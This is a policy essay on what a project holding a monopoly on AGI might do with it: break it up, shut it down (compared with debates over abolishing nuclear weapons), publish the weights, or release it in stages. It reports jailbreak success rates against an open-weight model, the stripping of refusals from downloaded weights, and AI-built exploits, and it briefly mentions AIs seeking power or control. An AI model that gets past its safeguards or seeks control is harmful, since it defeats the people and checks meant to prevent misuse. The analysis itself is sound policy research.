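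Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold in some cases even when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, but in others secret research ruins it. Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers had a reason to offer this because several other countries were close to being able to build a bomb. But the bargain is designed to keep the laggard from ever catching up, so it could prevent a race while leaving the leader in charge forever.

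### Whether rivals would race anyway

Secrecy might not help a holder avoid a race. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explains why he no longer thinks that openness about AGI would intensify the race and reward whoever cut corners. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever a project announces, and expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret project anyway. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. Secrecy would mainly exclude the public and the scientists who might notice that the AI was unsafe.

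Kokotajlo would let the public know what the latest systems can do and let outside researchers study them, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. He says he isn't confident about this. His argument undermines the idea that an AGI project can prevent a race by hiding its progress, but it doesn't show that a break-up is harmless, because it concerns rivals who are already racing. If a single project has stopped everyone else by controlling the supply of chips, giving three companies their own weights and data centres could start a new race.

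*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence provokes rivals. If the winner could overcome everyone else's nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project's data centres before the project finished. If a rival's spies could steal the technology, the project would lose its lead. The leader would avoid these responses only if rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide an enormous industrial effort, or if rivals thought they might win, in which case the race would be dangerously close.

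They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Their own example shows how fragile this restraint is. An American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, would choose to build it. It would choose not to if inspections lowered the chance of China building one to below 10%.

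This argument applies most strongly before the project succeeds. Once the project has a decisive advantage, an attack would come too late. If its advantage is smaller, rivals still have reason to attack it or catch up. Breaking it up into three American companies would hardly reassure China, which would see the same technology in the same country. Katzke and Futerman would favor verified limits on everyone. Any break-up meant to calm the international race would also have to give foreign governments some protection, perhaps the right to inspect the successors.

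More hopefully, a break-up might leave several powerful AIs in a stable balance. European states in the eighteenth century repeatedly formed coalitions against whichever of them threatened to dominate the rest, and AI developers and their governments could do the same. A successor with a small lead might beat any one of the others but not all of them together. If better AI becomes steadily harder to build, or each new model takes months to train, a lead of a few weeks won't grow into domination before the others respond. If one AI went wrong, several sound ones might also be able to contain it, whereas a mistake in the only superintelligence could be permanent.

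An even split would help create such a balance, because each successor would begin with the same weights and none would have a decisive lead. But the balance depends on self-improvement being slow compared with the gaps between rivals, and the whole danger of the original project was that it might be fast. If one successor doubled its AI's abilities every week, a month's lead would mean four doublings, and a coalition against it might form too late. Competition could also gradually favour AIs that pursue power over those that spend effort on helping people, even if all of them started out well behaved. The balance also requires defence to be about as easy as attack. Otherwise one bad system, or a small group with a stolen copy, could do enormous damage before the others stopped it.

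## Whether a capability can be given up once others know how to build it

A holder who feared both a lasting monopoly and a race among successors could shut the project down and destroy its systems. Nobody would then have AGI, but many people would still know how to build it. They might attempt reconstitution, which means rebuilding the lost capability with whatever knowledge, people and equipment remain. No government has faced this choice with AGI. The closest precedent is the long argument over whether the world would be safer without nuclear weapons.

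### Schelling's case against zero

In 2007 Henry Kissinger and three other American statesmen revived the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons, and President Obama endorsed it in April 2009. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Schelling (2009) complained that hardly anyone had explained why such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons.

He began with what it means to "have" a bomb. In 1976, two years after India exploded a nuclear device, he had asked whether India had the bomb, and concluded that whether it could make one mattered much more than whether a finished weapon was sitting in storage. Switzerland, he said, didn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. So the useful answer for any country is how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, having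 already built some, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its staff and supplies.

If governments abolished nuclear weapons, rebuilding them would take longer, but the scientists and laboratories would remain. Governments could also cheat. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a home freezer, and Thomas Schelling thought only a whistle-blower would be likely to expose it. A responsible government would have to assume that others had kept some plutonium, so it would keep some too.

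If war threatens after governments have given up a capability, each government expects its rivals to start rebuilding it, so it starts as well. Schelling pointed out that nobody had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the Second World War was over.

The first government to rebuild its nuclear weapons would briefly have a monopoly. It could bomb its rivals' weapons facilities, threaten to bomb them unless they let in inspectors or saboteurs, or try to kill the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. Each would count as self-defence. Schelling also thought that rivals "might, just might" agree to rearm together with small arsenals. But he mostly expected former nuclear powers to keep plans for rebuilding ready for immediate use, so that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". He supported deep cuts in the American and Russian arsenals but preferred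 not to eliminate them.

The argument depends on the numbers being small. A country with one bomb can threaten a country with none, but a country with 1,001 bombs has no such power over one with 1,000. Even a few days' lead could matter in a race that starts from zero.

Schelling had been working on this problem since 1962, when he published an article on the role of deterrence in total disarmament. *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, by the political scientist Sagan (2009), cites both articles for the concern that disarmed states would race to rearm in a crisis and the winner could then strike with less fear of retaliation. In 2009 Schelling thought deterrence among disarmed countries still deserved as much careful analysis as ordinary nuclear deterrence had received.

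### Replies to Schelling

None of the main replies denies that the ability to rebuild would survive. In 1984, the journalist Jonathan Schell based his plan for abolition on this ability, as Perkovich and Acton (2009) describe in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*. Countries would destroy their weapons but keep nuclear material, trained workers and factories ready to produce new ones within weeks. A country thinking of cheating would know that its rivals would soon rearm too. Schell argues that the ability to rebuild would not lead to a race, because nobody would gain much by winning it. In a review of Schell's book, McFarlane (1984) was mostly disappointed but saw value in the idea that dismantling weapons moves the world from moments to months away from annihilation.

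Whether Schell is right depends on how long the first country to rebuild would be the only one with bombs. That time is the delay before its rival notices, plus any difference in how long the two need to rebuild. If both need four weeks and inspectors raise the alarm after two days, the first country has the only bombs for two days. If it has secretly kept enough parts to rebuild in one week, it has the only bombs for more than three weeks.

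Perkovich and Acton, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, doubted that Schell's arrangement would be stable. Inspectors would have to know where the factories were, so an enemy might find out too and destroy them before they produced anything. A government might also start rebuilding just to show resolve, and so provoke the race it wanted to avoid. The defence expert Michael Quinlan thought it imprudent to count on the worldwide wisdom that this kind of deterrence would need. Sagan replied that a world with many nuclear arsenals needs just as much wisdom, and that mistakes there would do more harm.

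Perkovich and Acton argue that a technology can be banned even if, like nuclear weapons, it can't be disinvented. Governments banned CFCs, the chemicals that made a hole in the ozone layer, with great benefit, though everyone still knew how to make them. If inspectors could catch nuclear cheating early and other countries would then stop it, a crisis would not have to start a race. Schelling's claim about crises therefore depends on whether those conditions are met, and Perkovich and Acton are far from sure that governments can meet them.

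Perkovich and Acton expect most violations to be ambiguous. For example, inspectors might find a secret uranium enrichment plant that had not yet made weapons-grade uranium, and governments would argue about what it was for and how urgently to act. The UN Security Council would probably be the enforcer, and any of its five permanent members could veto action against itself or a friend. Automatic penalties would avoid the veto, but powerful states would probably reject them. In *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010), Perkovich and Acton called enforcement harder and more important than verification.

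Sagan is more hopeful because he thinks great powers without nuclear arsenals of their own would be more frightened by a small violation, and so more willing to act together. But this helps least when the violator is itself a great power. Schell noted in *The Power of Abolition* that if Russia cheated, the United States could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

Governments giving up nuclear weapons would probably insist on keeping some ability to rebuild them. In a democracy, the opposition would attack any leader who gave up the last weapons without keeping that ability. South Africa is the only country to have eliminated a nuclear arsenal it built itself, and it did so in secret.

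In *Thinking About Global Zero*, O'Hanlon (2010) proposes that the disarmament treaty set rules for rebuilding nuclear weapons. Countries could rebuild if another party broke the treaty, or perhaps if one developed an exceptionally deadly engineered pathogen, and they could take their suspicions to the Security Council before a rival finished its bomb. The United States would keep dormant facilities that could produce a modest number of warheads within months, and other countries could do the same. O'Hanlon would not let any country keep nuclear material ready for use, because that would leave the weapons too central to military planning. However, he wants the United States to reserve the right to rearm even if the Security Council rejects its evidence. If every country reserved that right, the rules would do little to restrain them in the kind of crisis Schelling described.

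Alex Bollfrass, who worked on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center, another US research institute, answered Schelling in two blog posts. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part I*, disputes the claim that any major power could hide the material for a bomb. Only nine countries have enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium outside international inspection to try, and most of them have so little that inspectors could check their declarations with great certainty. But the United States and Russia made so much during the Cold War that even thorough checks would leave several hundred bombs' worth unaccounted for. Bollfrass hopes to shrink that margin by having both countries exchange and check records decades before they disarm.

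His other post, *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), argues that the first country to rebuild a few bombs could not dictate to the rest. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that doesn't win wars. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the Confederacy held out until its armies were surrounded. He argues that governments that had agreed to disarm would already accept this and would have prepared a swift conventional response to cheating. They would weigh the downsides of rearming rather than simply rush to strike first.

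This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a country could conquer the world with a few bombs. It works less well against Schelling's scenario, in which the winner bombs laboratories and weapons plants, because a few bombs might be enough for that. Bollfrass also assumes that countries friendly enough to disarm would stay friendly.

### What would survive an AGI project

Schelling's question about schedules, applied to an AGI project that has shut down, is how many AGIs someone could run and how soon. The answer depends on what the shutdown left behind: published methods, people who worked on the project, chips, and perhaps a hidden copy of the weights. The times below are rough guesses based on how long it now takes to train a model, build a data centre or open a chip factory.

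| What is gone | What a rebuilder would have to do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| The running systems, but not every copy of the weights | Load a copy onto enough chips | Days |
| Every copy of the weights | Train the model again | Several months to a year |
| The weights and the experienced staff | Teach new engineers, then train | One to two years |
| The weights and all record of the methods | Rediscover the methods, then train | One year to several |
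| The weights and the large data centres | Make chips and build data centres, then train | Two to three years |
| The weights, the data centres and the advanced chip factories | Rebuild the factories first | Five years or more |

Weaker AI models would probably survive too, and could shorten all these times by doing some of the research and engineering.

Published methods are the hardest to remove, because papers and code are already on computers all over the world. Even if the project had kept its best ideas secret, its success would have proved that AGI was possible, as Gwern pointed out. Researchers who know a problem has a solution can be much more persistent.

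Losing the staff might matter more than it seems. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, writing in The Independent, recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, because the work would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand people, many for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated. Machinists learn some of the skills needed for bomb parts only on the job. Perkovich and Acton infer that if nobody trained replacements, building a bomb would eventually be as hard for former nuclear powers as for any other country. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accordingly treats lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of people, materials and institutions as well as weapons.

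A machinist's unwritten skills are lost when the machinist dies. AI engineers also have skills they have never written down, but they probably leave more of their work in a form that others can reuse. Their training code can sit in an archive for 50 years, and a surviving AI model might be able to help a beginner understand it.

Losing the chips would delay rebuilding the most, but their owners would want to keep them for other work, and fewer would be needed as methods improved. If power needs kept falling at the rate Amodei guessed for training costs, a five-gigawatt training run would need only about five megawatts five years later. A ban on AGI research should slow these improvements, though some discoveries about narrow AI would probably still help.

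### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more at almost no cost, whereas the plutonium for one bomb makes only one bomb. A model with two trillion learned numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Schelling's freezer would hold dozens of these drives, and they give off no radiation. Bollfrass's answer to the freezer doesn't work for weights, because inspectors can compare a country's plutonium with what its reactors could have produced, but someone could have copied a file any number of times. Even an honest holder couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy, and it might not know if a thief had taken one.

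Large-scale computing is much easier to find than nuclear material or enrichment plants. O'Hanlon notes that detectors can pick up well-shielded nuclear material only from within a few dozen metres, and that countries can hide enrichment plants rather well. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide, so monitoring compute could probably catch a large training run even if nobody could verify that the weights had been deleted. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so someone with a hidden copy could run a small number of AGIs in an ordinary-looking data centre.

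This weakens Schell's idea of deterrence through the ability to rebuild. A cheater with a hidden copy could have AGI again within days, while the countries that deleted theirs would need months to train a new one. Governments could remove this advantage by keeping sealed copies for emergencies, but then they would not have given up the capability, and any of them could break the seal.

Unlike a few bombs, a few AGIs could help design better AIs or earn money to rent more chips. This also weakens the reply that the first to finish couldn't dictate to everyone else. If the AGIs could improve quickly on the computers available to them, a small secret project might gain the decisive advantage that MacAskill and Hadshar describe. If they needed gigawatts of power to get much better, other countries would probably notice in time to act. How much computing power AGIs need to improve matters more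 for a shutdown than whether inspectors can find every copy.

The temptation to rebuild AGI would also be more constant than it is with nuclear weapons. Countries want nuclear weapons mainly because they fear other countries, so better relations can reduce that desire. Companies and governments would want AGI's cheap labour even in peacetime. The ban on CFCs was easier to accept because industry found substitutes. Narrow AI could replace some of what AGI would do, but certainly not all of it.

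A shutdown binds only the project that shuts down. If a foreign rival is a year from building AGI and still has its chips, it can continue and become the new holder. The project's founders could prevent this only if the controls on chips outlasted the project.

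## Whether opening the technology would spread the means of mass harm

A project could open its AGI to other people instead of destroying it. The danger then is proliferation, which can happen without a race. A man who wants to start a pandemic would be just as dangerous if every AI company had merged or agreed to slow down. A project that sells access can refuse to serve him, but if it publishes the weights, he can run his own copy in private.

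### Why publication is permanent

Developers can't recall a published model because they don't know who has copies. They could publish a safer version later, but nobody would have to switch to it.

The safeguards may not last either. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also filter and monitor its use. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so someone with their own copy of the model can run it without them. That person can also remove the refusals by changing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds.

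Some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, barely resist misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The testers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but the nonprofit SaferAI got similar results with the previous version, GLM-5.2. That model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

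A holder that keeps the weights private this year can still publish them next year, but it can't make published weights private again. That is a good reason to wait when in doubt, though a holder could give the same reason every year and never publish.

### How the risk grows with the number of users

If *n* people or organisations have the model, and each independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

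If *p* is 0.1%, the risk is about 1% with ten users, passes 50% with the 693rd, and reaches 63% with a thousand, even though each user is no more dangerous than before.

This is a useful warning, but its assumptions are questionable. Much of the uncertainty is about the technology and so applies to every user at once. Perhaps AGI can't get anyone past some practical obstacle, such as obtaining the materials for a weapon, in which case a million users are as harmless as ten. Suppose there is a 90% chance of that, and a 10% chance that each user has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A single user still creates a risk of 0.1%, but the total grows differently:

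| Users | Each has an independent 0.1% chance | 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, and then 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

Wide release looks less alarming in the second version, but partly restricting access also looks less useful. Cutting the number of users from 1,000 to 500 lowers the risk from 63% to 39% in the first version. In the second, it lowers the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because 500 users are already enough to cause a catastrophe if the technology allows one.

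The value of *p* also depends on who the users are. A thousand hospitals, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, create a total risk of about 0.1%. Ten extremist groups with a 1% chance each create a risk of almost 10%. A project that sells access can choose its customers, so it should worry more about whom it serves than about how many. Publishing the weights removes that choice, and the risk also builds up over time. If each user has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, a hundred users create a 9.5% risk in the first year and a 63% risk over ten years.

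Finally, the formula treats users only as possible attackers, though some would work on vaccines or fix software. As long as the total risk is small, it is roughly *n* × *p*, so if opening the model to a hundred times as many people also made each of them a hundred times less likely to succeed in an attack, the total would hardly change. The disagreement about opening AGI is therefore largely about whether defences would improve as fast as access spread.

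### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to keep this secret, but other scientists would rediscover it. Governments could also threaten terrible punishments, but a few people would build the bomb anyway. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom thinks this was luck, and that the next invention might be worse.

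Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first changes in certain ways. At present, governments can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes in secret, and countries can't reliably cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and some, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

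Published AGI might create what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. What counts as too easy depends on how much harm each attack does. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. AGI would help malicious groups more if they mainly lack expertise than if they mainly lack materials or laboratories, since it could do an expert's work for less than an expert's pay.

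Bostrom treats arms races as a different kind of vulnerability. In an arms race, ordinary motives such as fear are enough to make a government do something terrible, so even a few actors can be dangerous. Without such a motive, very few people would want to destroy a city, so a few actors would be much less worrying. But if one person in a million would do it, which Bostrom thinks is probably an underestimate, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, and publication could reach all of them.

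Reducing the number of such people would lower the risk less than proportionally. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the number needed to devastate civilization could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving their number would reduce the risk by only about 7.5%, because in most cases 5,000 would still be enough. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%. The last column of the table shows the same effect, which suggests that a project can't make publication safe by discouraging only some of the bad actors.

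The general remedies Bostrom considers are drastic. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. Bostrom says he is leaving out nearly all the objections to such a system. He thinks mass surveillance would be necessary if a biological discovery let a single malicious person cause a pandemic that killed billions. As a commenter on the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out, this claim is conditional, though some readers take him to mean that the world needs mass surveillance whatever happens.

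He also suggests a milder measure, in which governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Selling access to an AGI while keeping the weights private follows the same principle, and it doesn't require people to wear surveillance cameras.

The hypothesis doesn't imply that a holder should keep its weights private forever, because a vulnerability can close when someone invents affordable protection. But if no one does, the world stays vulnerable, and Bostrom thinks destruction may keep its advantage over protection in some areas no matter how advanced technology becomes.

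### The case for wide access

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different approach, called defensive acceleration or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. People would speed up technologies that protect against attack, and favour those that work without a central authority. For example, cleaner indoor air can slow the spread of many airborne diseases, whether or not anyone knows who released them. More secure software can stop both criminals and governments from reading someone's messages.

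Bostrom's similar principle of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection comes first or at least soon after. Buterin puts more emphasis on speeding up protective technologies, because he distrusts the concentrated power that slowing everyone else down would require.

A holder could pursue defensive acceleration without publishing its AGI, by using it to develop vaccines and secure software and giving away the results. The argument for publication is that the holder won't think of every defence, or can't be trusted to try. A small hospital or water company might never become an approved customer, but it could run a published model to check its own systems. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release of GLM-5.3 but accept that defenders can use its abilities too.

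Publication could also restrain the holder, who might otherwise use the only AGI to seize power. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, compares the present situation to the early web, when, in Mozilla's view, one company tried to control how everyone got online. It describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models, and East African farmers who use a phone to diagnose cassava disease offline. These users own their models, so no supplier can cut them off.

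Such examples support publishing modest models, but identifying a farmer's diseased leaf doesn't require an AGI. The argument about restraining the holder is more relevant, but publishing the AGI wouldn't give others as much compute as the holder has. If the holder can run a million copies and a newspaper can afford ten, the newspaper may be able to investigate the holder's conduct, but it can't do much to resist. That gap wouldn't limit a terrorist who needs only ten copies to carry out an attack.

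### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, consider what happens when attackers and defenders become more capable at the same time. In one of their models, an attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed.

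Suppose the software has ten flaws, the attacker and defender each find some at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side finds two, the attacker can use 1.6 on average. That rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

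Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever the defender can eventually cover every weak point and covering a point stops attacks there. They add that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. This slightly favours publication, since people who use the same AGI would probably find many of the same flaws.

In practice, defenders can find a flaw long before they have protected everyone from it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments with fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. GLM-5.3 worked out the original flaws from the fixes and compromised six recent versions of the browser. With about $1,000 worth of computing, it built an attack that could read the files of anyone who loaded a particular web page. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that a flaw is useless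 to attackers once the defender knows about it, but these flaws could still be exploited after Mozilla had published the fixes. Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering updates faster, but some users will always be slow to install them.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If AI writes software faster than defenders can check it, defenders may never reach the point where more effort helps them. But if the holder used its AGI to find and fix nearly every flaw before anyone else had access, attackers would gain little from a published copy.

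Biology is probably harder for defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and their conditions may not hold there. Once a programmer has fixed a software flaw, copying the fix takes almost no effort, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and injected into billions of people. It may also do nothing against the next pathogen. Air filters and protective masks work against many pathogens, so defenders could perhaps cover most weak points with them, but making and installing enough would take years. A holder could therefore have good reason to release an AGI's hacking skills long before its skills in biology, if the two can be separated.

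### Removing the dangerous knowledge first

The Chinese company Moonshot recently tried to separate a model's skills in this way. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because a user who gets past a refusal can't recover knowledge the model never learned.

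Moonshot then tested how well the model could exploit real software flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the tasks. The new model solved 90.5% when trained on the full data and 81% in the released version, so the cuts to the data removed only about a sixth of the gain. Most of the improvement seems to have come from better general skills in programming and problem-solving, which nobody could remove without making the model much less useful.

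Restraint by one developer also does little if others don't follow. Moonshot reports that an open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could download that one instead.

Removing data might work better in biology, where an attacker may need specialised facts as well as general skill. But an AGI, by definition, can do nearly all the work that human researchers do, including learning a subject from books. A project could probably make a narrower model safe to publish by leaving out data, but it is less clear that a model made safe this way could still be an AGI.

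### How long a monopoly would last

All this matters less if other people will soon publish something just as capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models with the best closed models available to the public. He measured each open-weight model's lag from the date when a closed model first reached the same overall score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released a month earlier, because the gap grows every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

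The gap is larger for hacking. In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older models and found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

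If an AGI project's rivals kept up the same pace, its monopoly on AGI would last for months. A project that reached AGI in January could expect someone else to publish a comparable model by the summer. Publishing its own weights in January would bring the danger forward by about half a year. Defenders would lose that time to prepare, which could still do great harm, but this is very different from creating a danger that would otherwise never have existed.

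There are reasons to expect a longer monopoly. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Today's followers can also train on the outputs of the leading models and hire people who worked on them, so a project that sold nothing and kept its staff would be harder to follow.

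A gap of a few months could also become more important. If the project's AGI doubled the speed of its research, a rival 93 days behind would be missing twice as many improvements as before. With a fast enough intelligence explosion, the project might gain a decisive advantage before anyone published an AGI, and could then prevent publication. But that would be suppression, which requires power over other people.

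Governments already seem to doubt that they can limit dangerous skills to people they trust. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users.

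An AGI holder that refuses to publish because of terrorists has to explain how it will stop other developers from publishing. If it can deny them chips for ten years, keeping its weights private could give the world that long to build defences. If it can't, it may gain only the few months before a comparable model is free to download.

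## Releasing the capability in stages

Even a few months could help if defenders got to use the AGI before attackers did. This is the idea behind staged diffusion, which means releasing a capability to wider and wider groups, with time or conditions between the steps. For example, a project might first let software companies use its AGI to repair their products, then give hospitals and universities access a few months later, and sell it to the public after that.

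Whoever plans such a release has to decide who gets access at each stage, what form that access takes, and what must happen before the next stage begins. For example, a software company might receive repairs written by the AGI but be unable to give it instructions. It might instead be allowed to instruct a version with or without filters, or it might receive a copy of the weights. The project can later withdraw any of these forms of access except a copy of the weights.

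### What opens the next stage

If the stages open on fixed dates, outsiders can easily check whether the holder keeps its word, and a water company knows how long it has to prepare. But each stage would open on schedule even if the company wasn't ready or the AGI had turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous.

A test can track the danger more closely, though a lot depends on what the testers measure. They might test the safeguards and open the next stage once professional hackers have spent 1,000 hours failing to get past the filters. Or they might test whether the outside world is prepared, and wait until 90% of hospitals have installed the latest security fixes. Good filters may be enough while the project has the only AGI, but they won't protect an unprepared hospital from someone else's unfiltered copy.

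Whoever sets the pass mark can decide the result. A holder that wanted to keep its AGI to itself could demand proof that nobody will ever get past the filters, which no developer can give, while one that needed revenue could set an easy test.

Leaving the decision to the holder is the most flexible arrangement, since the holder can speed up when a rival is close or stop when it discovers a spy. But outsiders can't tell why the holder is waiting, because a careful holder and a power-hungry one would both say that the world isn't ready yet.

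### Why the capability spreads while the leader stays ahead

The capability will keep getting cheaper for others to reproduce, whatever the holder decides. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) treat a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that its developer spends on computing power for training, written *p* = *f*(*i*). Over time, *f* rises because better chips provide more calculations per dollar and better algorithms get more performance out of each calculation.

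This has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders get something better than before, which they call the performance effect.

The savings can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips' computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. If both rates applied to AGI, its training cost would fall about 3.6-fold each year, so a $1 billion training run would cost about $22 million three years later. But by then, a developer still spending $1 billion could train a model that would originally have cost $45 billion.

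A large company reaches a new capability first, a smaller one follows, and eventually a hobbyist can afford it. By then the large company is far ahead again. In practice its lead may grow faster than this, because the largest developers also increase their spending and keep their best methods secret. The main exception is a task where further improvement stops being useful. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better digit reader would give its owner almost no advantage today.

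In the model, anyone with enough money can buy chips. Controls could slow the spread, but they would get harder to enforce each year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

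Toner therefore distinguishes the most advanced AI at any given time from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. A government can try to track the most advanced AI by watching the largest data centres, but it can't keep a fixed capability scarce for long, because within a few years a home computer might be enough to run an AI that has it.

### Adaptation buffers

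Toner would use the delay instead of trying to make it permanent. She calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. The buffer can start before the capability exists if researchers can clearly see it coming, so governments can lengthen it by forecasting better as well as by slowing the spread.

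Many of the preparations don't involve AI. Toner's examples include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of work societal adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. The paper recommends it alongside limits on access, because those limits also block beneficial uses and become less practical as the number of developers grows.

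The leading developer can also use its better models for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even when its models can't get much better, it could run far more copies than an attacker could. They expect this to work less well in biology.

Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed. She is pessimistic about the world's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse and is much less hopeful about adapting to AIs that try to take control. An AGI project could face both problems. If an intelligence explosion produced new ways to attack computers, crops and people in the same month, defenders would have to prepare for all of them during the same buffer.

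### A nine-month timetable

Suppose a new AGI immediately finds 900 serious flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids. The project gives access to defenders at month 0, to vetted users at month 3 and to everyone at month 9. The defenders repair 60 flaws a month by themselves, and the rate rises to 120 once the vetted users join in.

| Month | Who has access | Flaws repaired | Flaws still open |
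|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defenders | 0 | 900 |
| 3 | Defenders and vetted users | 180 | 720 |
| 6 | Defenders and vetted users | 540 | 360 |
| 9 | Everyone | 900 | 0 |

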